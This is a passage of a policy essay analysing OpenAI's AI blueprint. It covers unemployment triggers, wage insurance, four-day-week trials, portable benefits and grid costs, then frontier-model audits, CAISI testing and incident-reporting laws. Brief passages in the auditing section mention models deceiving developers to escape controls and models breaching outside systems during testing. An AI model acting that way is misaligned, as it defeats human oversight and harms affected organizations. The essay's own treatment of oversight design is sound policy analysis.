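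However, longer unemployment benefits would miss many of the people whose joblessness set off the alarm. States generally require recent earnings, and wage insurance is based on the difference between an old wage and a new one, so a graduate who had never had a job would get neither. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for new workers who have searched for some time without success, though only at around 10% unemployment. Paying 500,000 young people $1,000 a month for six months would cost $3 billion, a reasonable price for acting on an uncertain signal. Congress could let the occupational trigger start small programs like this one and pay everyone only after total unemployment rises.

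### What each part of the package achieves

**Longer unemployment benefits.** Anthropic's review of the evidence concludes that extending benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage job searches and helped families keep up essential spending. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) also finds that generous support generally has limited effects on work. She adds that the usual worry, that people will take longer to find jobs, matters less if AI makes jobs permanently scarce.

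**Wage insurance** pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference. The trade program covered half of the lost wages, up to a cap, for up to two years for workers aged 50 or over. Someone who lost a $48,000 job and took one at $40,000 would get $4,000 a year.

Hyman and colleagues studied 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared those just above and just below the age limit. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which reduces employment, so they used workers with denied petitions to separate the two effects. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, though the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, not counting the subsidy, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more than workers just under the age limit, who earned $68,630 on average. The gain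 came mainly from returning to work sooner, and the researchers found no sign that people settled for worse jobs. Higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments more than covered the program's cost.

Those are unusually good results for a labor program, but they come from a small scheme for workers around 50. If AI reduced hiring across many occupations at once, people with wage insurance might take jobs that others would have filled. Similar programs in Canada and Germany had few participants and produced weak or unclear results. Canada gave people only 26 weeks to find a full-time job, but more than 40% of the eligible American workers who found new jobs took longer than that. The cap would also need reconsidering, since AI threatens some well-paid occupations. Half the difference between a $150,000 programming job and a $60,000 replacement is $45,000 a year, and a subsidy that large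 might not pay for itself.

The research group OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials of regular cash payments, partly with Altman's money. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's, so the $12,000 a year in payments left them roughly $10,500 better off. They didn't find better jobs, and improvements in stress and mental health faded after the first year.

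Most of these people already had jobs, so the trial is limited evidence about emergency payments to people who have lost theirs. Finland ran a closer test in 2017 and 2018, when it paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep the money if they found work. They worked about six days more in the second year than the comparison group, although a change in benefit rules that year makes the result harder to interpret. Neither study suggests that a few months of cash would lead many people to stop working or looking for work.

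Speed is a bigger problem, because paying benefits quickly can let fraud and errors through. During the pandemic, Congress created a benefit for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as the self-employed. AEI's *Dem policymakers plan to exploit AI job fears*, which opposes bringing it back, puts fraud and improper payments across the emergency unemployment programs of those years at over $200 billion. States could reduce the risk by setting up identity and earnings checks before any trigger fires. OpenAI's proposal gets the order right, because it would make existing programs work at scale before adding the automatic package.

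**Training vouchers.** The evidence on retraining is mixed. In a large federal experiment, job seekers who could get help from counselors earned more, but access to money for training brought no clear further gain within 30 months. A 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance found that participants earned about $3,300 less in their fourth year than similar unemployed workers. Hyman later compared workers whose petitions happened to go to stricter or more lenient investigators, and found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. His comparison is more convincing because chance largely decided who got help, but the workers received longer unemployment benefits as well as training.

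Some short programs that train people for particular employers or industries have done better, with gains from a tenth to a third or more in randomized trials. They screen applicants carefully and mostly serve low-wage workers, so an unemployed accountant might benefit less. A voucher that people could spend on any course would also lose the link with employers. And if AI keeps changing which skills are valuable, nobody can be sure a job will still exist when the course ends.

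### How the extra help would end

Crews asks how often social programs phase out in practice. Congress created temporary extra unemployment benefits in response to recessions nine times between 1958 and 2020, and all nine programs ended. The pandemic programs expired in September 2021. The Great Recession program lasted from July 2008 to December 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*, and it lapsed five times because Congress failed to renew it promptly.

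Crews can also point to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that began as a temporary measure in 1975 and that Congress made permanent three years later. Lawmakers kept it largely because they decided it worked, but an automatic program might continue without anyone making that decision.

An occupational trigger makes this risk worse. If AI permanently reduces the number of junior programmers, the employment gap in exposed occupations could stay above 10% long after young people have found other careers. The rule for ending the program should therefore depend on whether people are finding work in any occupation. Congress could reduce payments in steps as the share of young people with jobs recovered, and end the program after two years unless it voted for an extension. A single cutoff would be a mistake because a small change in the figures could start or stop payments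 from one month to the next.

### Benefits that follow the worker

Portable benefits, which follow workers from job to job, would protect people without any trigger. Crews dislikes the larger system OpenAI has in mind, but says portable benefits would mean more flexibility in another context.

A Miami Herald column calls health insurance the main obstacle to long-term help for the unemployed. Federal law generally lets people who lose a job keep their employer's plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the full premium plus 2%. At the average price of family coverage in 2025, that comes to about $2,300 a month, which is more than the average unemployment benefit of about $2,000 a month.

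Congress would have to change the tax rules first. Employers' contributions to health insurance are exempt from income and payroll tax, but most employees who buy their own policy pay for it with taxed income. Since 2020, employers have been able to give workers tax-free money for a policy the worker chooses and keeps. Congress could build on this by requiring every employer to contribute in proportion to the hours a person works.

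Retirement savings are an easier case because people can already move their accounts when they change jobs. But many part-time workers and nearly all contractors get no employer contribution. Congress could let a single account take payments from several employers and clients. States can do little of this alone because ERISA, a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits, overrides most state rules for employer plans.

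Contractors raise another legal problem. If a company pays for their benefits, courts have a reason to treat them as employees, who would be owed the minimum wage and overtime. A 2023 Utah law prevents this under state law, and Congress could do the same nationally. Companies might then offer small benefits to contractors who ought to be employees. A federal law could reduce that risk by setting a minimum contribution and keeping the existing tests for employment.

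Someone still has to pay for a fully portable plan when a person has no employer. From April to September 2021, Congress paid the whole premium for people who had lost their jobs and wanted to keep their former employer's plan. An automatic package could include the same subsidy.

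## Sharing gains as shorter hours, benefits and access to AI

OpenAI also proposes measures for people who keep their jobs, including shorter hours, better benefits and cheap access to AI. Employers and AI companies would bear much of the cost, so legislators have to work out how to get them to pay.

### The arithmetic of a 32-hour week

OpenAI asks governments to encourage "time-bound 32-hour/four-day workweek pilots with no loss in pay", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. The pilots would have to hold output and service levels constant. If they succeeded, employers would make the shorter week permanent, let staff save the hours as paid leave, or do both.

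A worker who produces 100 units in 40 hours would have to raise hourly output by 25%, from 2.5 units to 3.125, to produce the same 100 units in 32 hours. If hourly output rose by only 15%, the worker would produce 92 units for the same pay, and the labor cost of each unit would rise by almost 9%.

At 2% growth a year, roughly the long-run American average, output per hour would take just over eleven years to rise by 25%. Workers would get no pay rise above inflation during that time, because all the gain would go into shorter hours. A 36-hour week needs an 11% rise, which would take between five and six years. AI could speed this up, but workers would still give up higher pay for more free time.

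Some jobs require a person to be present. A nursing home that needs one aide on duty at all times has to cover 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 aides working 40 hours or 5.25 working 32. AI that speeds up paperwork doesn't change those numbers, so moving to a 32-hour week without reducing service would mean hiring 25% more aides.

### What the trials found

In the largest study of the four-day workweek so far, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Wen Fan and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six English-speaking countries. The companies spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time before reducing hours, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. They aimed to cut hours by 20%, but New Atlas' *Four-day workweek makes for healthier, more satisfied workers* reports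 that the average week fell only from about 39 hours to 34.

After six months, burnout had fallen and job satisfaction and mental health had improved relative to those of employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. The benefits were largest for people whose own hours fell most. More than 90% of the companies that cut hours kept the arrangement, which suggests it hadn't hurt them badly, but the researchers didn't measure company-wide productivity.

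The 2022 UK pilot, which covered 61 organizations with about 2,900 employees, has more business data but no comparison group. The University of Cambridge reports that 71% of employees felt less burned out, and that sick days fell by 65% and departures by 57% compared with the same period a year earlier. Revenue rose by an average of 1.4% at the 23 organizations that supplied figures. This is a poor measure of output, because UK prices were rising by about 10% a year and the average leaves out most of the organizations. A year later, at least 54 of the 61 still had the policy and 31 had made it permanent, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024). The UK pilot and the six-country study probably share some participants, since the same Boston College researchers surveyed staff for both.

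Most participants in Iceland's trials, which ran from 2015 to 2019, worked 35 or 36 hours a week instead of 40, though the trials are often described as a four-day week. Utzet, Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, report that stress fell and family life improved among some 2,500 public workers, with another 354 as a comparison group. Unions then negotiated contracts that gave 86% of the country's workforce shorter hours or new options to negotiate them.

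Far fewer people used those rights. *On firmer ground* (Haraldsson, Kellam and Trickett, 2024) reports that 51% of workers surveyed in 2021 and 2022 said they had reduced their hours. The figure was 71% in national government and 41% in private companies, but only 21% in hotels and hospitality and 10% in fishing and farming. The most common arrangement was one shorter day a week, and only 6% got a whole day off every two weeks. Haraldsson and colleagues also call for more staff in health care and education, in line with the nursing home example.

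None of these trials required the 25% productivity gain that OpenAI's proposal does.

| Trial | People on shorter hours | Comparison group | Weekly hours | Rise in hourly output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six countries | 2,896 | Staff at 12 companies | 39 to 34 | 15% |
| UK, 2022 | About 2,900 | None | 38 to 34 | 12% |
| Iceland, 2015–2019 | About 2,500 | 354 workers | 40 to 35 or 36 | 11–14% |
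| OpenAI's proposal | – | – | 40 to 32 | 25% |

### Avoiding the bias from volunteers

Employers who join these trials usually expect them to work, so a design agency with too many meetings is probably more likely to volunteer than a hospital with no spare staff. Most of the well-being figures come from employees' own answers, and employees know that their day off may depend on the results. The comparison companies in the six-country study were all American and included a disproportionate number of nonprofits and social services.

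Results are less encouraging from France, where a national law cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000. One study in the review by Utzet and colleagues covered 11,607 employees of the state energy companies and found no significant overall change in how healthy they felt, but a slight decline among blue-collar workers. Another found that young men rated their health worse after the reform. France made a smaller cut than OpenAI proposes, so the comparison is inexact, but these findings are a reason not to assume that a general law would produce the results that volunteers report.

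A better pilot would choose by lot which workplaces start immediately and which start a year later, so that the second group can serve as a comparison. A Swedish trial in 2005 and 2006 randomly assigned public workplaces, with 636 employees in total, to either normal hours or 25% shorter hours for 18 months. Employees with shorter hours slept better and felt less stressed. But the government paid for extra staff, so the trial couldn't show whether the original staff could have maintained output on their own.

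Random assignment doesn't help if every participating employer volunteered. A state government could include its own reluctant offices in the random assignment and pay private employers enough to attract some that wouldn't otherwise join. It could then compare claims processed, errors and waiting times, and check whether employees were working unpaid on their day off.

OpenAI's requirement that output stay constant also needs rewording. If employers have to maintain output, those that struggle will hire extra staff or drop out, which will make the results look better than they should. The pilot should instead fix hours and pay, and measure output. To test whether AI can make up for the lost hours, it should give both groups the same AI tools but shorten hours for only one. OpenAI could run this test on its own staff, which it plans to expand to about 8,000 people, according to *No "New Deal"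 for OpenAI*.

Congress could push the whole economy toward a 32-hour week by changing the 1938 law that requires overtime pay after 40 hours. A bill that Senator Sanders introduced in 2024 would lower the threshold to 32 hours over four years and forbid employers to cut pay. However, overtime law exempts most salaried managers and professionals, including many of the people whose work AI can do. Unions could also bargain for shorter hours. The United Auto Workers demanded a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay during its 2023 strike but didn't win it. Its president, Shawn Fain, testified in favor of Sanders's bill the following year.

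### Larger employer contributions

Better benefits are a more practical way to share small gains. OpenAI suggests that employers put more into pensions, cover more of workers' health costs or help pay for child and elder care. If AI makes a worker on $60,000 a year 5% more productive, the employer could cut the working week by about two hours or pay up to $3,000 a year into a pension.

Sharing gains through pension and health contributions instead of pay would make the payroll tax problem slightly worse. A $3,000 pay rise would bring in $459 for Social Security and Medicare, but $3,000 in employer contributions would bring in nothing. A tax credit to encourage these contributions would therefore cost the government the lost payroll tax as well as the credit.

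OpenAI also proposes "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity. Layoffs often raise output per remaining worker, so people who kept their jobs could get a bonus partly because their colleagues lost theirs. A formula that excluded gains from layoffs would avoid this. Congress could require or subsidize larger contributions, but federal benefits law prevents states from doing much.

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* goes too far in saying that American companies have never voluntarily shared productivity gains. In 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day and shortened their shifts, largely because so many were quitting. But employers have less reason to do that in late 2026, when few are hiring and workers have fewer jobs to move to. Without a law or a union contract, most gains will probably go to shareholders, or to customers if competition forces prices down.

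### A formal say for workers

OpenAI wants workers to have "a formal way to collaborate with management" on AI. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* says that this describes a union, and that the blueprint uses that word only once. Without a union, a company's AI committee could break American labor law if it bargained over hours or job duties. The Wagner Act forbids employers to create or control organizations that negotiate with them over working conditions, and in 1992 the National Labor Relations Board applied this rule to committees that a company had set up with its employees.

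Congress voted to relax the rule in 1996, but President Bill Clinton vetoed the change. Unions had opposed it because they feared that employers would use compliant committees to keep them out. Only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union, so giving most workers a real say would require either many more unions or a new law.

One model is Germany, where employees can elect a works council and employers need its agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration board decides. Since 2021 councils have had a clearer right to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. They can negotiate compensation for people affected by layoffs, but they can't veto the layoffs.

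The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called for broader collective bargaining in its 2025 AI agenda. Some unions have already won specific terms. After a 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America got studios to agree not to require writers to use AI and to tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. Workers and managers are most likely to agree about the dangerous or repetitive tasks that OpenAI would start with, while the harder disputes are over jobs that people want to keep. A useful law would require employers to give notice and consult before using AI to cut jobs, and penalize those that don't.

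### Moving into care work

TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* reports that OpenAI expects displaced workers to find jobs in what it calls the "care and connection economy". Demand for care is likely to grow as the population ages, but low pay is a serious obstacle. Home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $35,000 in 2024, so someone who left a $60,000 office job for this work would earn about 40% less. Teaching and nursing pay more but usually require years of training.

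There are about 4.3 million of these aides. If they work an average of 30 hours a week, raising their pay by $5 an hour would cost about $34 billion a year, which is more than a 5% tax on AI services might raise. Medicaid pays for most long-term care, so the federal government and the states would pay much of the cost. States could raise Medicaid rates and require care companies to spend the increase on wages. But the 2025 tax law cut projected Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years.

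*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* calls the plan a closed loop in which the government pays displaced workers to provide care and no wealth is created. But care is a valuable service, and it also lets relatives take paid jobs. The essay is right that somebody has to fund it. If AI's profits go largely untaxed, the government will have trouble paying for the care jobs.

### What a "Right to AI" would contain

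OpenAI would make AI affordable for schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. Lehane (2025) had earlier given the company's clearest account of the idea in *To get AI right, it should be a right*. He described a baseline of free tools that would keep improving but exclude the most advanced systems, along with training, safety testing and the ability to move one's data to a competitor.

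Baseline access to AI may not be enough to keep competition fair. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper for G20 ministers, warned that AI could deepen the advantages of large institutions if only they could afford the most capable agents. A small law firm with a free chatbot would still be at a disadvantage against a large one with hundreds of agents. Legislators should therefore define the baseline by the tasks people need to do, such as preparing a tax return or running a small shop, and update it every year.

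OpenAI doesn't say who would pay for the baseline. It could discount access, as it does under its current deal with the US government. Federal agencies pay nothing for licenses that normally cost $15 per user a month and half price for usage, and OpenAI has extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments. If the federal government instead paid $15 a month for each of roughly 270 million adults, it would spend nearly $50 billion a year.

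This would also be a large subsidy for the companies that sell AI. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* makes a similar complaint about the blueprint's research grants, calling API credits "a coupon for their own store". The essay contrasts the Right to AI with the New Deal's rural electrification program, which extended power lines to places that private companies had neglected. That program mostly made cheap loans to farmer-owned cooperatives. A modern equivalent might fund libraries or universities to run openly available models.

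A program can be good even if it benefits a seller. Food aid benefits supermarkets, and few people would abolish it for that reason. Lehane's emphasis on choice also partly addresses the concern, because a voucher that people could spend with any provider wouldn't favor OpenAI in particular. But Lehane says most of OpenAI's users already use free versions, so a general subsidy would often pay for something people already get for free. Public money would do more good if it went to training, help for disabled users and better tools for schools that can't afford them.

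OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* compares AI to electricity. American electric utilities generally have to serve everyone in their area, and regulators approve their prices. The comparison doesn't extend to either rule.

### Universal basic compute

In 2024, Altman suggested a more ambitious form of access on the podcast *All-In*. Under what he called universal basic compute, everyone would receive a share of the computing power behind a future AI model. They could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

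People can pay rent with cash, but they would have to sell computing power first, and its price could change sharply. If businesses and consumers spent $500 billion a year on AI services and the government distributed a tenth of that capacity equally, each resident would get about $146 worth a year. If the price then fell by 90%, the same allowance could still run the same tasks but would sell for about $15. A fixed percentage of all capacity would hold its value better, because people would receive more computing as the industry grew.

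Giving people a share of computing power works best as insurance against a future in which AI does most valuable work and computing power remains scarce. People who had lost their wages would then own something valuable. If computing power became abundant, their share might be worth very little even though they still had no wages. The government would also have to buy the computing power, collect it from companies as a tax or persuade them to donate it, just as it would with shares for a wealth fund. Cash would be more useful for most people, since they could still spend it on AI.

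### Who pays for a faster grid

Cheap AI needs a lot of electricity. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. The blueprint calls for tax credits, other subsidies or public equity stakes to speed up construction, and for narrow federal authority to approve power lines between regions. States currently approve most power lines, so one state can hold up a project that would benefit several others. Congress would have to expand that federal authority.

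*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that this help would go directly to companies building data centers. OpenAI's Stargate project plans nearly 10 gigawatts of capacity, which would use about 2% of current US electricity if it ran constantly. The criticism is fair for subsidies to power plants that mainly serve data centers, but weaker for transmission lines between regions, which also give other customers access to cheaper power and reduce the risk of blackouts.

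The blueprint says data centers should pay for their own energy, but that wouldn't fully protect other customers. When data centers increase demand faster than supply can grow, the market price rises for everyone. PJM runs the grid that serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year starting in June 2025. That comes to about $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it.

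If a utility builds lines for a data center that never opens, it may also recover that cost from its other customers, including households. Ohio regulators addressed this in 2025 by making new data centers served by AEP, a large utility, pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Other states could copy that rule without waiting for Congress. They could also require data centers to bring new generating capacity with them or use less power when supplies are tight. These requirements would do more than the Ohio rule to hold down other customers' bills.

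## Auditing advanced models and reporting incidents

The second half of OpenAI's blueprint moves from the economy to the dangers of AI models. Its ideas include audits of the riskiest models, reports of incidents and near-misses, and an "AI trust stack" for checking where AI content came from and what AI systems did.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the auditing and incident-reporting proposals were good ideas. According to Tech Policy Press, both had already appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed.

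OpenAI gave more detail two months later. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, proposes a federal framework with three kinds of check:

1. An outside firm audits each large developer every year to see whether it follows federal safety requirements and its own safety framework.
2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models, evaluates the most capable ones before public release.
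3. Organizations certified by CAISI periodically assess security, monitoring and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

The most detailed critique came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that later won one of OpenAI's grants. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a markup with the same title as OpenAI's paper, goes through the framework provision by provision. Khan mainly objects that most of these checks depend on test methods, definitions and auditors that don't exist yet.

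### Which models and companies

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip that performed 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform that many, at a cost of about $140 million if each hour cost $2. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

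Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so a company can reach the same capability with less computing each year, and a dangerous model may eventually fall below a threshold based on computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) instead covers any general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps up with the technology, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. Congress could use computing power and revenue to decide which developers must submit models for testing, then use the results to decide which models need a full audit.

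Khan compares the audit requirement to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. A revenue test mostly solves that problem, because a company with $500 million in sales can afford an auditor. But the test would miss a well-funded laboratory that had built a very capable model and sold nothing.

### Who audits and who pays

Under OpenAI's framework, each developer would hire and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that has proved dangerous in accounting. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the energy company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by limiting the other services auditors could sell to their clients and creating a board to inspect and discipline audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They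 would also make auditors disclose their financial ties and require a waiting period before anyone moved between an AI company and an auditor.

A better solution is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. Some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks on the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits involve more judgment than measuring pollution, but the incentive is the same. Congress could charge each large developer a fee and let CAISI assign the auditors.

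It could also leave out private auditors. Khan points out that governments usually accredit private assessors when there is too much work for officials, as with the many cloud services that want to sell to federal agencies. But there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be able to start sooner, and they could use classified weapons information that private firms can't see.

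The weakness of this plan is CAISI. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials fired a new CAISI director within days, and that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over AI capabilities. Still, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it signed testing agreements that month with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

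A draft House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, 250 of them would use the whole budget, leaving nothing for secure computers. Khan expects the shortage of people to matter more than the cost of running tests, because CAISI has to compete with AI companies' salaries. CAISI would also have to hire many of its experts from the companies it evaluates, and OpenAI's framework contains no rules on conflicts of interest.

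CAISI could test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, while private auditors could check security, record-keeping and whether managers follow the company's own rules.

### What auditors get to see

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor also compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. An audit is much broader than a model test, because a model can pass every test even if the company doesn't protect its files from theft or its managers ignore warnings. The paper includes models that only a company's own staff use, since those can cause harm too.

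The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the time and access for each.

| Level | Time | Access | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information | Mainly facts about a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's word |
| 2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice |
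| 3 | Years | Nearly all internal information | Risks across the company, with few assumptions taken on trust |
| 4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information | Whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything important |

Level 1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all frontier developers and want the leading ones to reach level 2 within about a year. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so an auditor who reports today that a company is safe is still trusting that the company hasn't hidden anything.

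A level 2 audit takes months, so a company that releases new models several times a year can't complete one before every release. The paper recommends a thorough periodic review of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture. It also recommends extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring between reviews. Each finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed. OpenAI's annual audit covers only the periodic review, although its framework would add a CAISI evaluation before major releases.

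Developers don't want to give evaluators their models, because thieves could copy them. But an evaluator who sends test questions through the developer's own service reveals them, and the developer could then train the model to pass. In August 2026 AVERI, an auditing institute founded by former OpenAI employees, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the test combined approved redactions in the software with hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what code it is running. The pilot still relied on Google for part of the process. It weakens secrecy as an excuse for refusing access, but it didn't cover the interviews and internal records that a level 2 audit needs.

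### What standard they apply

If an auditor checks only whether a company keeps its own promises, the company can pass by promising very little. OpenAI's framework partly avoids this by adding federal requirements, but they are vague. Developers would have to control "severe risks", which OpenAI never defines, and would decide what to redact from their published reports. Khan suggests that companies also file the unredacted version with a regulator, who could check what they removed.

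CAISI can ask a model for help with a cyberattack and see whether the attack works, but there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or the chance that people lose control of a system. OpenAI puts both of these risks at the center of its framework and wants CAISI to develop ways to measure them with AI companies and others, partly using measurements that the companies supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement "defines what counts as dangerous".

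CAISI has to consult the companies because they employ most of the experts. It could limit their influence by publishing its draft methods, inviting outside comment, explaining each change and having independent researchers repeat the tests. Federal agencies already have to do most of this when they write binding rules. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of just confirming results on tests the company picked.

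### Whether a failed test can stop a release

Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block its release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise, and OpenAI gives no date for that.

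The deadline rule is the worst part of the design. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month and three companies submit one each. The third model is released untested, and this is most likely when competition is fiercest. Khan would replace automatic permission with a limited extension. For example, Congress could give CAISI 30 more days and require it to publish what it had already found.

OpenAI proposes one indirect penalty. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems on government devices without a recognized safety evaluation. That would give companies a commercial reason to submit their models, but the rule doesn't clearly require a good result.

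Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

The case for a power to block is strongest for the worst harms. Bad publicity and lawsuits can discipline a company whose model gives poor financial advice, but they are little use after a model has helped someone spread a pathogen. Khan thinks disclosure and liability would work well enough for most other problems.

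A power to block models could also be abused. A president could delay a model to punish its developer or help a competitor, and a mistaken block would keep useful tools from people who defend computer networks. The FAA is an imperfect example too. It left much of the safety work on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and 346 people died in two crashes. The FAA grounded the plane afterward for 20 months, but officials can recall an AI model in the same way only while its developer still controls every copy.

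Because of these risks, CAISI's power to block releases should be narrow. It could block a release only if a model failed a published test for a short list of catastrophic harms. It would have to give written reasons, and the developer could challenge the decision in court within days. A model that failed any other test would get a public warning.

By September, OpenAI had moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for mandatory national rules and said governments should set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. But he didn't propose letting an agency order a company to stop. He also endorsed four bills that the California legislature had passed, including SB 813, which would set up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would make AI auditors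 register and meet standards of independence.

### Learning from near-misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots didn't trust an agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents to a separate agency immediately.

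An AI law could copy this division. Developers would have to report serious harm quickly and could face penalties for that harm, while engineers could report near-misses in confidence. CAISI could take NASA's role, as long as another agency imposed the fines. However, only a few large companies build frontier models, so removing names may not hide where a report came from, and legal protection would matter more than anonymity.

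The state laws deal mainly with actual harm. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents."

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
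| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |

SB 53 also makes developers publish a report with each new frontier model and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Its maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the law relies heavily on publicity. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent verification of key disclosures, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026).

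New York's shorter deadline matters less if companies can argue that nothing reportable happened. Most incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already occurred. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt.

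OpenAI's June framework covers only incidents involving "deployed models", but several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing. In September Lehane proposed that developers promptly notify any organization whose security their model breached during development or evaluation, if the model materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The victim could then respond, but other developers would learn nothing unless the report also went to a central body.

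Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but Khan wrote four years later that the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies had to report. A law on AI incidents could avoid the same delay by listing a few clear events, such as theft of a model or any unauthorized access by a model to an outside system, and letting an agency add others. It still wouldn't cover models that anyone can download, because the developer can't see what happens to them.

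### The AI trust stack

OpenAI's trust stack covers both content and actions. For content, the most developed tool is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). OpenAI sits on the coalition's steering committee, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Software that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made or edited a file, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if someone changes the file.

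In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports laws that would require AI tools to add signals of origin to images, audio and video. These signals help honest publishers prove where their work came from, but they won't stop a determined forger. A forger can take a screenshot or use a tool that adds no record, so a missing record proves nothing about where a file came from. Hidden watermarks survive some kinds of editing, but a forger can avoid them by using a model that doesn't add them.

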